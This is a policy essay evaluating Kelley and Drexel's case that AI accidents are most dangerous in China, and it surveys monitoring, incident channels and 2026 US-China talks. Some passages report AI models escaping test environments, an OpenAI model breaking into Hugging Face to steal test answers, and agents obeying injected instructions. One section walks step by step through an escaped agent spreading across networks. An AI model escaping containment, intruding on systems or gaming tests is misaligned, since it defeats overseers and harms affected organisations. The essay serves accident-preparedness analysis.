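# Hannah Kelley and Bill Drexel's proposals for US policy on AI accidents in China

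## Why Kelley and Drexel expect AI accidents in China, and what they proposed

Policy researchers Hannah Kelley and Bill Drexel argued in 2023 that the danger of a disastrous AI accident was greater in China than anywhere else, and that the United States should prepare for one. An AI accident is unintended harm from building or using an AI system. The worst accidents are AI catastrophes, which demand the highest level of state response, at first exceed or defeat that response, and kill many people or destroy a great deal of wealth.

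Kelley and Drexel were colleagues at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and made their case in three short texts. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, published in Foreign Affairs in May 2023, contains nearly all of the argument. They answered questions about it in Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, which ran in the China-Russia Report newsletter the same year. *Behind China's Plans to Build AI for the World*, published in Politico Magazine in November 2023, covers a related subject, China's effort to build AI systems for other countries.

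At CNAS, Kelley researched US technology strategy and international cooperation on responsible technology use, and launched and ran the centre's task force on biotechnology. Kelley is now a policy advisor at the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, according to CNAS. Drexel worked at CNAS on AI, technology competition and national security, and is now a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, focusing on US–India relations and AI competition with China. Drexel earlier did investigative research in Xinjiang, the region where Beijing runs its most intrusive surveillance.

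### The argument

Kelley and Drexel model their argument on Chernobyl. During the Cold War, most people who worried about nuclear technology worried about nuclear war, but the era's worst nuclear disaster was a power station accident involving a flawed reactor, operator mistakes and a government that handled the crisis badly. Kelley and Drexel think AI could follow the same pattern, with Washington focusing on the arms race and overlooking the risk of an accident. They have several kinds of accident in mind, though their examples all come from outside China. Trading algorithms could crash a market, as they did in the "flash crash" of 2010, which briefly wiped out a trillion dollars' worth of stocks. An AI-powered cyberattack could spread far beyond its target, as the NotPetya malware did after Russia launched it against Ukraine in 2017. They also mention drug researchers who used AI to come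 up with 40,000 potential biochemical weapons in less than six hours, although this was not an accident and instead shows what a malicious user could do.

Kelley and Drexel argue that Chinese authorities suppress reports of disasters and falsify death tolls, so the public never learns from them. They call this "disaster amnesia". In the United States, the media report bad accidents, people get angry, and legislators write new rules, as Ohio's were doing in 2023 after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed at East Palestine. Chinese business owners face much less of this pressure and can get away with being careless. The Chinese public is also enthusiastic about technology, having heard little about it going wrong. Drexel told Webster that America was in its "Black Mirror phase" and China still in its "Star Trek phase". Kelley added that hard lessons had moved America from Star Trek to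 Black Mirror, and did not expect China to follow any time soon.

Kelley and Drexel think China's ambition adds to the risk. China aims to become the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and they argue that in a contest between great powers, the challenger usually accepts more risk than the incumbent because it has to catch up. Their precedents include Mao's Great Leap Forward, whose forced industrialisation led to some 30 million deaths from famine, and China's hurried entry into the satellite launch business in the 1990s, when a rocket came down on a Chinese town.

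Officials hide accidents because reporting bad news to their superiors puts their careers at risk. Early warnings therefore get lost, and small mishaps have time to grow. In the 1990s, at least one million Chinese people contracted HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions. Local officials suppressed the evidence for years, and many of them were later promoted.

Kelley and Drexel use the word "danger" for two different claims without distinguishing them: that careless firms and a state in a hurry would make accidents more frequent, and that officials who hide warnings would make an accident worse once it had begun. Their evidence about severity is much better than their evidence about frequency.

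### What the evidence can show about AI laboratories

The only figures comparing American and Chinese attitudes to AI itself come from a poll Ipsos reported in 2022. In it, 35 percent of Americans saw more benefit than risk in AI, against nearly four in five Chinese respondents, the most optimistic of any country surveyed. But a poll of the public doesn't show how Chinese engineers test a model before release. Kelley and Drexel also cite surveys of engineers in American AI labs, who may be more safety-conscious than the public, but they have no such survey for China. Their closest evidence is a remark by Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese technology executive, that Beijing tolerates AI risks that would frighten off American politicians. Kelley conceded to Webster that optimism alone need not make China more dangerous, and instead emphasised the loose safety culture behind it, meaning the habits and incentives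 that determine how seriously an organisation treats hazards.

In 2018, the scientist He Jiankui produced the first gene-edited babies, working in secret and botching the edit. According to Kelley and Drexel, he at first won praise in China, but outrage abroad led the government to reverse itself. The case shows that a determined researcher could get a reckless experiment past whatever oversight existed. But it is a poor guide to a company where hundreds of people train a model together, and He Jiankui acted deliberately. The outcome also slightly weakens their argument, since Beijing did respond to foreign pressure and the scientist went to prison.

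The 2011 collision of two high-speed trains near Wenzhou is an awkward example for a theory about censorship, because the public found out about it. There was an outcry, officials buried the wreckage, and the government named scapegoats and promised reform. Kelley and Drexel say the effect on public safety was limited, though they give no accident figures from before and after. If they are right, Wenzhou shows that exposure does not guarantee reform. It is less clear how far this applies to AI companies, which compete for customers at home and abroad.

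SARS and COVID-19 are the strongest examples on the list. Chinese officials covered up the 2002 SARS outbreak for about four months, and the disease infected more than 8,000 people worldwide and killed 774. Beijing then spent $850 million on public health systems meant to prevent a repeat. Yet weeks passed between the first recorded COVID-19 case in Wuhan and January 20, 2020, when officials admitted that the virus spread between people. By then seven million people had left the city. That the failure recurred despite the spending suggests that it was caused by officials' incentives rather than a shortage of equipment. A company that found its AI model doing something dangerous would report to officials with the same incentives.

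But an outbreak begins among patients and hospitals that the state can keep quiet, whereas an AI failure that spread through software would appear on computers in other countries even if no one in Beijing admitted it. Concealment would matter most for an accident that started slowly inside China, such as the release of a pathogen researchers had designed with AI.

Kelley and Drexel also suggest that COVID may have begun with a high-tech accident. Opinion in the US government has since moved towards this view. In *Red Lines*, a CNAS report on the security risks of Chinese AI, Remler (2026) notes that the FBI, the Department of Energy and, since January 2025, the CIA all judge a laboratory incident in Wuhan the most likely origin. If the agencies are right, COVID is also evidence for the claim about how frequent accidents are, although in biology labs rather than AI companies.

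Kelley and Drexel's argument has two weaknesses. They picked disasters as their examples and did not compare how often similar projects go wrong in democracies. Their theory is also hard to test against China's record on AI. They acknowledged in 2023 that the country's AI drive had not yet produced any crises, but if officials hide accidents, outsiders would see a clean record even if accidents had happened.

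### What they asked Washington to do

Kelley and Drexel kept their recommendations to the last two paragraphs of the Foreign Affairs article. There are four:

- Put the risk of an AI catastrophe in China at the top of the agenda. They call getting this priority right "the first step".
- Restrict the commercial flow of easily weaponised AI research to China. Both industry and government would do this, and they would also cover research that leaves through joint ventures and Chinese investments.
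- Use American diplomacy to champion global AI safety standards.
- Monitor potential safety concerns in advanced AI labs around the world, together with other countries, and use what this turns up to draw up contingency plans for failures with "spillover effects". A contingency plan settles in advance who does what if a given accident happens, and spillover is harm that reaches other countries.

Kelley and Drexel add in passing that American companies and the US government should strengthen their own safety work, since the country that leads in AI also runs a high risk of damaging failures.

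Drexel told Webster in the interview that limits on selling advanced chips to China were a step towards keeping the most dangerous capabilities out of its reach. He also wanted strong international norms but did not expect China to keep to them without solid verification. Kelley replied that a standard at least gives other countries something concrete to judge behaviour against. In Politico Magazine, the two called on the United States to offer other nations the education, tools and infrastructure to start their own AI efforts, as an alternative to China's.

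In the three texts, neither Kelley nor Drexel proposes a US–China hotline, a channel for notifying the other side of an incident, or a bilateral dialogue on AI safety. When Webster asked whether Washington and Brussels were talking to Beijing about the dangers of AI, Drexel answered that it was too early to tell how such talks would go, and did not recommend any.

### The objection that China regulates AI

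Kelley and Drexel expected sceptics to point out that Beijing had been quicker than others to regulate AI. They replied that much of this regulation is meant only to keep companies obedient to the government and competitive with Western rivals, and to suppress information that threatens the regime.

That was a fair description of the rules in force at the time. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Sheehan (2024) explains that China's first AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, required companies to carry out safety evaluations. But the Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and the evaluations were meant to stop politically sensitive content and content that infringed citizens' economic or social rights. Remler thinks little has changed. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, systems must reflect "socialist core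 values", and developers must register their public products and pass a broadly defined security assessment before release.

Sheehan's account of what happened next fits less easily with the 2023 argument. In 2021 Wen Gao, who directs a major AI lab and is the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI, co-wrote a paper warning that an AI able to improve itself would by default lead to catastrophe. After ChatGPT came out, Andrew Yao, perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, began giving similar warnings more often. In July 2024 the party leadership called for an AI safety oversight system in its five-yearly blueprint for economic and social policy. The call appears in a passage on disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, separate from the section on AI-generated content. Sheehan infers that the leaders had large-scale threats to public safety in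 mind, though it remained unclear which ones.

In Kelley and Drexel's theory, a country becomes cautious when its public lives through disasters and hears about them. But China's scientists seem to have picked up their concern about AI safety from foreign colleagues, through joint meetings and papers, and then taken it to officials. They can influence policy this way because academics have more say in policy in China than in the United States. In the interview, Drexel had called the Chinese writers on AI safety "somewhat peripheral", which was reasonable in mid-2023 but soon went out of date.

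Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced models, and identified 11 research groups that wrote a large share of them. In February 2025, leading experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. But Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that the association mainly represents China abroad and does not test models itself, although several of its member bodies do. They suspect that the government backs it chiefly to get a seat in international discussions.

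TC260, which writes many of China's technical standards for AI, has more influence over companies. In 2026 it set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting, and TC260's priorities for the year include the safety of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. TC260 has since published a 90-page report on agent risks.

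The party's top leadership has also changed its language. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China must keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control", and asked for early warning and emergency response systems. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), the source of the quotation, was written to collect encouraging statements, so it doesn't show how typical they are. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Sheehan also heard Chinese policy advisers repeat an old party maxim that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, which is very close to what Kelley and Drexel said about ambition.

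### The objection that China lags behind

Kelley and Drexel also anticipated the objection that the most capable systems, and therefore the riskiest, are American. They answered that engineers can steal, copy or clone an advanced model, tinker with it and strip out its safety features, and that Chinese technology companies are very good at adapting what others have made.

This has held up well. Remler estimates that Chinese models were roughly 3 to 12 months behind the American frontier over the two years to mid-2026, and says they stayed that close in large part through "adversarial distillation", in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all reported such attacks and named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anything dangerous that American labs develop is therefore likely to exist in Chinese labs within about a year.

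Chinese developers are still some months behind, so new kinds of capability, and the risk of accidents with them, appear first in the United States. The danger can be greatest in China only if Chinese developers' carelessness outweighs their later start.

Remler has the most detailed evidence on this, and much of it is worrying. No technical paper on a Chinese model mentions tests for biological risks, even though Chinese rules nominally require safeguards against them. When developers moved to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, some of their safeguards largely failed. On one set of harmful biology questions, the refusal rate of Tencent's models fell from 98 percent to 6 percent, and that of ByteDance's fell from 96 percent to 7 percent. US government testers also found that agents running on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than agents running on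 American models to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had inserted.

These numbers are at best an indirect sign of safety culture, because they mostly measure resistance to misuse and attack. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens can still cause an accident. Remler wrote the report for the think tank where Kelley and Drexel had worked. It argues for treating Chinese AI as a threat, and its conclusions are sometimes harsher than its findings. Remler writes that Chinese developers are doing "nothing" about biological risks, a few paragraphs after crediting Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with high refusal rates on harmful biology questions.

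The refusal rates that had collapsed later recovered, but Remler says this happened only after public benchmarks had exposed the problem. Remler takes this as proof that Chinese companies patch their models to match published scores, which may well be true. It is also an example of what Kelley and Drexel thought China lacked, because somebody published a safety failure and the companies responsible fixed it. Chinese developers release many of their models for anyone to download, so researchers abroad can run such tests, and censors in Beijing cannot stop them from publishing the results.

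## Monitoring foreign AI labs and planning for an accident that crosses borders

In Foreign Affairs, Kelley and Drexel give two sentences to their proposal to monitor AI labs abroad and plan for accidents that spread across borders. They don't say which agency would do the monitoring or what it would look for. In the interview with Joe Webster, Drexel returned to the idea, this time for Chinese labs in particular and as a fallback in case norms failed and verification came too late.

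### What outsiders can see

Both texts cite as a precedent US monitoring of accident risks at Chinese biology labs, nuclear reactors and space operations. Neither gives an example, but the Taishan nuclear power station in Guangdong is a good one. In June 2021 Framatome, the French company that helped build and run the plant, warned the US Department of Energy of a radiological threat there and asked permission to use American technical help. It also accused the Chinese regulator of raising radiation limits to keep the plant running, which the regulator denied. American officials looked into the warning and decided that the plant was not in crisis. China then acknowledged that a few fuel rods had broken, and the operator shut the reactor down at the end of July.

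The US government learned about the problem at the Taishan nuclear plant because a foreign company had engineers on the site and needed an American licence. Outsiders can also detect a serious reactor accident directly, since radioactive material drifts across borders. Swedish instruments detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government admitted the accident. Falling rockets are even easier to detect because radar can track them.

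Outsiders can observe much less about an AI lab. Its purchases of advanced chips and rentals of computing power suggest how large a model it could train, but not how carefully it tests its models. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to tell the government when foreign clients trained the most powerful models (POLITICO, 2024). The government would learn only that training was under way, and only if the client rented from an American company.

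Published models reveal the most about foreign AI labs. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the US standards agency NIST (2026) tested it on a simulated attack against a company's network. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best models NIST had tested completed it in six or seven. NIST concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if somebody told it to and gave it a way into the network. The simulation was easier than a real attack because it had no defenders and included a deliberate route in. Soon afterwards, an American security company found that Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment built by Britain's AI Security Institute, though according to Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*, it did not go on to hack anybody else.

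But outsiders can run these tests only after a company releases its model, and an accident could happen during development. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) says DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results. An employee could leak such results, but Kelley pointed out to Webster that whistleblowers in China have essentially no protection. Network traffic would reveal an escaped AI system only once it had started attacking other people's computers.

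Even the lab where an accident happens may not notice it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently did not know about the escape until roughly a week later, when Hugging Face described the break-in publicly. American analysts watching a Chinese lab from outside are unlikely to do better than OpenAI did with its own models.

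Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, suggest that the US government detect emergencies at American labs by interviewing staff regularly, running a hotline and placing auditors inside the companies. These methods require the lab's consent or legal authority, and Washington has neither in China. According to Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the London think tank Chatham House, Beijing will not accept inspections that give outsiders access to the training process or to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Monitoring can therefore give Washington a good idea of what released Chinese models can do and a rough idea of what Chinese companies could train next, but it is unlikely to give early warning of an accident.

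### Would monitoring make labs more secretive?

A foreign agency that collects information about a lab's failures looks a lot like a spy agency. Its informants and intercepted messages would also reveal trade secrets and military work, so Chinese officials would have reason to suspect it. Labs might respond by publishing less and keeping their staff away from foreigners. Outsiders would then learn less, because published models are their best source of information.

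Kelley and Drexel don't discuss this problem. They accuse Beijing of using spies to steal foreign companies' technology. Chinese labs probably assume that the Americans do the same, so a little more spying might not change the labs' behaviour much. But secret information is hard to use, because an American agency that learned of an accident from an intercepted message might keep quiet to protect its source, even if hospitals and banks needed a warning.

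The objection is much weaker against testing models that companies release openly. Some Chinese developers have repaired safeguards after foreign researchers published bad scores, which suggests that open testing can improve safety without making developers more secretive. It would help to run the same tests on American models and publish the results. If Washington mainly used the results to justify bans, Chinese companies would have a good reason to stop releasing their models. On balance, the proposal works best as open testing, even though that would miss accidents that never leave the lab.

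### Planning without a view inside the lab

Drexel developed the planning half of the proposal a year later in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), which he wrote with his colleague Caleb Withers rather than Kelley. The paper sorts crises by how well a state can respond to them. An emergency needs a local response and a disaster needs a regional one. A catastrophe at first overwhelms even the highest level of state response. An existential risk threatens to overwhelm every state and end in human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation.

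On this scale, the same accident could be a disaster in one country and a catastrophe in another that was less ready for it. Preparation can therefore make a crisis less severe even if it doesn't prevent the accident. Drexel and Withers recommend that the US government plan for AI catastrophes abroad that could affect the United States, and reduce the danger by making the country better able to absorb damage and recover. Although they think AI catastrophes are especially likely to start in China, none of their five recommendations involves monitoring foreign labs. The plan is better without it, because backups and up-to-date software help a hospital wherever the trouble started.

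In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in a complex system whose parts are tightly linked, because nobody can foresee how small failures will combine. Companies are now adding AI agents to such systems. Jackson expects damaging incidents to become routine, and argues that a country that copes well with them could overtake a rival that developed advanced AI first. If Jackson is right, where accidents begin matters less than Kelley and Drexel thought.

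Drexel and Withers also want the United States and its allies to agree on measures abroad that would limit a catastrophe, for example by building on existing norms for autonomous weapons and for AI in nuclear command. Those norms cover armed forces and offer little guidance on what to do when a private company loses control of an AI agent.

### An escaped agent, step by step

NotPetya shows how such an accident might spread. Russia hid the malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it then moved by itself through the networks of multinational companies. An AI agent could spread in a similar way if it escaped while a Chinese lab was testing how well it could hack. It would be harder to stop than NotPetya because it could look for a new way in whenever defenders blocked the old one. But a large model needs powerful servers, so the agent could not run on an ordinary office computer.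 It would have to control the infected machines from servers elsewhere, which defenders could target.

1. The agent finds a flaw in its test environment and reaches the internet. Quite possibly nobody notices, as at OpenAI. American planners can do little here except decide which office should receive a tip from a Chinese engineer and train its staff to recognise one. Otherwise the tip could sit unread for days.

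2. Using stolen passwords and unknown software flaws, the agent breaks into a company that makes business software. The company's security team sees an intruder but doesn't know that it is an AI. A plan would tell the team whom to call, and would give trusted defenders access to the best AI models. Hugging Face had no such arrangement in July 2026. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) recounts that it could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's leading models to analyse the attack. Without access, defenders may face an attacker with better AI than their own.

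3. The agent slips into a software update and reaches the company's customers in dozens of countries. Hospitals, ports and banks notice when their computers stop working. There would be very little time: WannaCry, another piece of malware from 2017, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. A plan would settle who gives advice and who can order machines offline. Without one, every organisation has to guess. During WannaCry some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough.

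4. Investigators trace the attack to China. American intelligence agencies now have to decide whether it is an accident or an act of aggression. A plan would say how much evidence the president needs before retaliating, and who should contact Beijing. If nobody has settled this, Washington could punish China for an attack that it never ordered. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise built on this kind of confusion. Players representing the CIA, the State Department and China, among others, received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI lab, followed by signs of foreign interference.

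5. The agent copies itself onto rented and hijacked servers in several countries. Cloud companies are the most likely to notice, because the copies use a lot of computing power. A plan would list these companies, establish the legal power to cut servers off, and identify hospitals and other essential services that share them. Otherwise one country might shut its copies down while others kept running next door.

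6. Companies restore their systems, and engineers notice flaws that could let the agent back in. A plan would already have set up an investigating body with the power to demand records from American companies. It still could not make the Chinese lab hand over its own. If Beijing refused to help, the flaw that let the agent out might never come to light, and another lab could repeat the mistake.

Knowing what was happening inside the lab would help most at the start. After that, the victims, cloud companies and governments outside China would have to do most of the work. Earlier tests of the lab's published models might still help at the fourth step, if investigators recognised the agent's behaviour from them.

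### What Washington has prepared

Withers returned to the subject in November 2025 with Egan and Michaels. Their paper, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, recommends that the government write "policy playbooks" setting out its legal powers in various AI emergencies and who must be told about each one. Separate playbooks would cover the practical response. The paper also recommends regular exercises with AI companies and a review board that can compel companies to give evidence. The closest US equivalent, the Cyber Safety Review Board, completed only three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025.

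The government had already started some of this work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, ran two AI exercises in 2024, the first of which included OpenAI and Microsoft. CISA can order most civilian federal agencies to act within hours or days, but it can only advise private companies. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told officials to add AI to their plans for cyber incidents. But the government has been slow to update such plans. The main national one dates from 2016, and its update was still unfinished in November 2025.

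Washington also lacks a reliable way to find out about accidents at home. CNAS notes that, as of July 2026, the government and researchers often heard about serious incidents only when companies chose to disclose them. A bill in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers of the most advanced models to report incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. The department would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious ones. Seven days is too slow for an agent that spreads like WannaCry. A California law sets a better deadline, giving large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

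Wilkinson and colleagues think governments should also prepare for the politics after an accident. They compared the 2008 financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19, and concluded that a crisis can lead rivals to accept agreements they had refused, but that governments respond best through existing institutions. WannaCry led Britain to reorganise its response to cyberattacks, but it changed little internationally because no institution had the authority to act. They therefore want governments to draft agreements in advance and give their AI safety institutes formal powers in a crisis. Chernobyl is Kelley and Drexel's main warning, but Wilkinson and colleagues count it as a success because it led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that the Cold War had blocked. Kelley and Drexel planned for the damage from an AI Chernobyl but did not discuss how to use the opportunity to reach agreements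 afterwards.

### How ready is Beijing?

Kelley and Drexel wrote in 2023 that the Chinese government's response to an AI crisis at home would be "calamitous". China has since done a fair amount of planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued an emergency guide for companies that offer generative AI services, which Zhang and colleagues describe. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and explains how companies should prepare for, detect, respond to and recover from them. It covers AI-generated cyberattacks, and recommends that companies automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs.

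Beijing now plans for AI emergencies, and in some ways its planning is ahead of Washington's. But the guide is for AI services, and the agent in the example escapes before its developer has released it. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at Chinese universities, also find that China's rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that its preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped. They want regulators to make developers test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safety measures for any model that has them.

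The plans also do little to address Kelley and Drexel's main concern, which was officials hiding bad news. An emergency guide is no use if officials won't admit there is an emergency, as happened in the first weeks of COVID-19.

One episode from early 2026 counts slightly against them, because it showed that Chinese authorities can act quickly on an AI hazard and tell the public about it. OpenClaw, an AI agent that anyone can download, became popular with Chinese technology companies and local governments. Central regulators soon restricted it in state-owned companies and government agencies, and China's national cyber emergency team warned publicly that it could misunderstand instructions and delete emails and important business data. But OpenClaw was a foreign product and the harm was small. Officials would have much more to lose by reporting a serious accident at a leading Chinese AI company.

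## Safety standards, talks with Beijing and warnings of AI incidents

Kelley and Drexel wanted American diplomats to champion global AI safety standards. In the interview with Joe Webster, however, Drexel doubted that China would comply without verification, which might come too late to be useful. Kelley thought a standard would still be worth having for judging other countries' conduct, and wanted democracies to write it.

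### What the two views mean for talks with Beijing

If Drexel is right, other countries can rely on a promise from Beijing only about as far as they can check it. Some promises about AI are fairly easy to check. If China agreed that its developers would build certain safeguards into their models, foreign researchers could download the published models and test them. A promise to report accidents is much harder to check, because outsiders would learn of an unreported accident only if the news got out some other way.

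Kelley's view allows a larger role for promises of this kind. Suppose both governments agreed to report an escaped AI system within 24 hours, and a Chinese one turned up on foreign networks after Beijing had said nothing for two weeks. Nobody could have forced Beijing to report it, but other governments could point to the rule it had broken, and foreign customers might hesitate to buy from the developer. The rule would have to be specific, because nobody can measure compliance with a general commitment to responsible AI.

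Kelley wants democracies to write the rules, which is hard to reconcile with bilateral talks, where Beijing has an equal say in every text. In 2023 Kelley wondered whether China's support for standards was "all for show". Beijing has since put much more work into that support. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, describes Chinese diplomacy as moving beyond infrastructure and technical standards to a broader effort to reshape the norms and institutions of AI governance. China also leads the World AI Cooperation Organization, a group of 29 countries that works on technical standards, according to Semafor's *Token diplomacy*. The United States is not a member.

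Trump said in November 2026 that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026), so Washington is not doing what Kelley and Drexel asked. If global standards emerge in the next few years, China may well have the larger part in writing them.

Neither Kelley nor Drexel proposed an incident channel, meaning an agreed line and procedure for one government to warn another of a serious AI incident. The closest proposal in the interview is Kelley's suggestion that the United States and its allies share lessons from their own mistakes, but this would not include Beijing.

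### How an incident channel would work

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, has published two designs. One, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, proposes a standing forum where officials would agree on what counts as a risk or an incident, routinely exchange information, set procedures for notifying each other, and review each incident together afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists, on both the civilian and military sides.

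Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, focus on the notifications. They define an incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This includes accidents and crimes, such as thieves stealing a powerful model and spreading it around the world, but not slow problems, such as a model that gets worse over time. They would handle attacks by either state elsewhere. The channel would be voluntary and carry only technical facts. Officials would not use it to assign blame, trade intelligence or argue about AI policy.

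Suppose an American lab lost control of an AI agent that then began breaking into companies in the United States and China. Under the arrangement Elmgren and Koh sketch, the lab's contact would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that deals with AI developers. CAISI's specialists would record on a standard form when the agent escaped, how it enters networks and what stops it. The State Department would send the form to the Chinese foreign ministry and to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator, whose specialists could ask CAISI questions. With luck, Chinese hospitals and banks would block the agent the same day.

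Elmgren and Koh say such a channel would improve on existing lines in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. Speed matters because an agent can spread within hours. The people at each end need enough expertise to tell a serious incident from a trivial one, and they need to agree on protocols in advance so that they don't argue about definitions during an emergency.

A resilient line stays open when the two governments are quarrelling. Elmgren and Koh would house it in civilian agencies because military contacts are especially vulnerable to political shocks. They would also have officials use it regularly between emergencies. The State Department has some experience of this from its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms control notices with Moscow.

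It is hard to decide how serious an incident must be before one side warns the other. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise, though the company found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. News that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face followed a month later. Neither incident clearly meets Elmgren and Koh's definition, since neither called for an urgent, large-scale response. A channel reserved for emergencies might not have been used for either. A lower threshold would give the channel's operators practice, but governments would have to reveal more about their companies' failures and might send each other too many notices. Discussing smaller incidents at regular meetings, rather than issuing alerts, seems the best solution.

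### How the existing lines have performed

Beijing and Washington already have a hotline for their leaders and a Defense Telephone Link for their militaries. Elmgren and Koh recount that both have worked badly. Calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered in 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. China did not use the defence link in 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, or in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. The defence link also requires 48 hours' notice of a call, twice the time WannaCry took to spread to 100 countries.

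A better phone line would not have helped in any of the four crises, because Beijing considered itself the injured party and kept quiet to show displeasure or gain time. An American AI accident that damaged Chinese hospitals could easily provoke the same silence. But if the accident happened in China, Beijing would have to place the call, and these four cases provide little evidence of whether it would.

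Godek and Elmgren are more hopeful. They take as their model the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers from both countries meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They conclude that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. But China cancelled even these meetings after Pelosi's visit, and they did not resume until 2024.

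Webster had raised a similar problem in 2023, noting that Beijing tied climate talks to the rest of its relationship with Washington. Drexel thought China was using the Biden administration's eagerness on climate as leverage and might do the same with AI. Elmgren and Koh argue that neither government will use the channel as leverage if both fear AI incidents about equally. They see signs of this shared fear in Washington's alarm over Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, and in Xi's warnings about loss of control.

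### The talks of 2026

After a single round of AI talks in Geneva in 2024, Washington and Beijing took up the subject again in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, and expected discussions to begin within four to eight weeks. Bessent said in an interview for CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) that the United States could hold talks because "we are in the lead".

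The discussions took about four months to begin. On the weekend of September 19–20, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks and pressed for an incident channel (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

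Xi then made a state visit to Washington. The White House announced the results late on September 25 and China's State Council confirmed them the next day, in nearly identical statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said the countries had "established" a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", would hold the next exchange "by November 2026", and had agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Beijing called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", said the next exchange would be "in November 2026", and referred to "AI incidents". The White House also said both sides had agreed to adopt Trump's term, "super intelligence", but Beijing did not use it. Neither government defined an incident.

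A person involved on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, that the two governments had run out of time and would take up the specifics in November. In *What Will China and the US Discuss in November's AI Dialogue?*, Yuyuan Tantian listed what they still had to decide: which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share, and what should happen if somebody failed to report. The last item goes further than the American researchers' proposal for a voluntary channel.

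In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the dialogue would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare their methods of testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that neither government had said who would staff the channel, what would trigger a warning or what the other side should do on receiving one. Bessent had promised swift warnings but had given no deadline.

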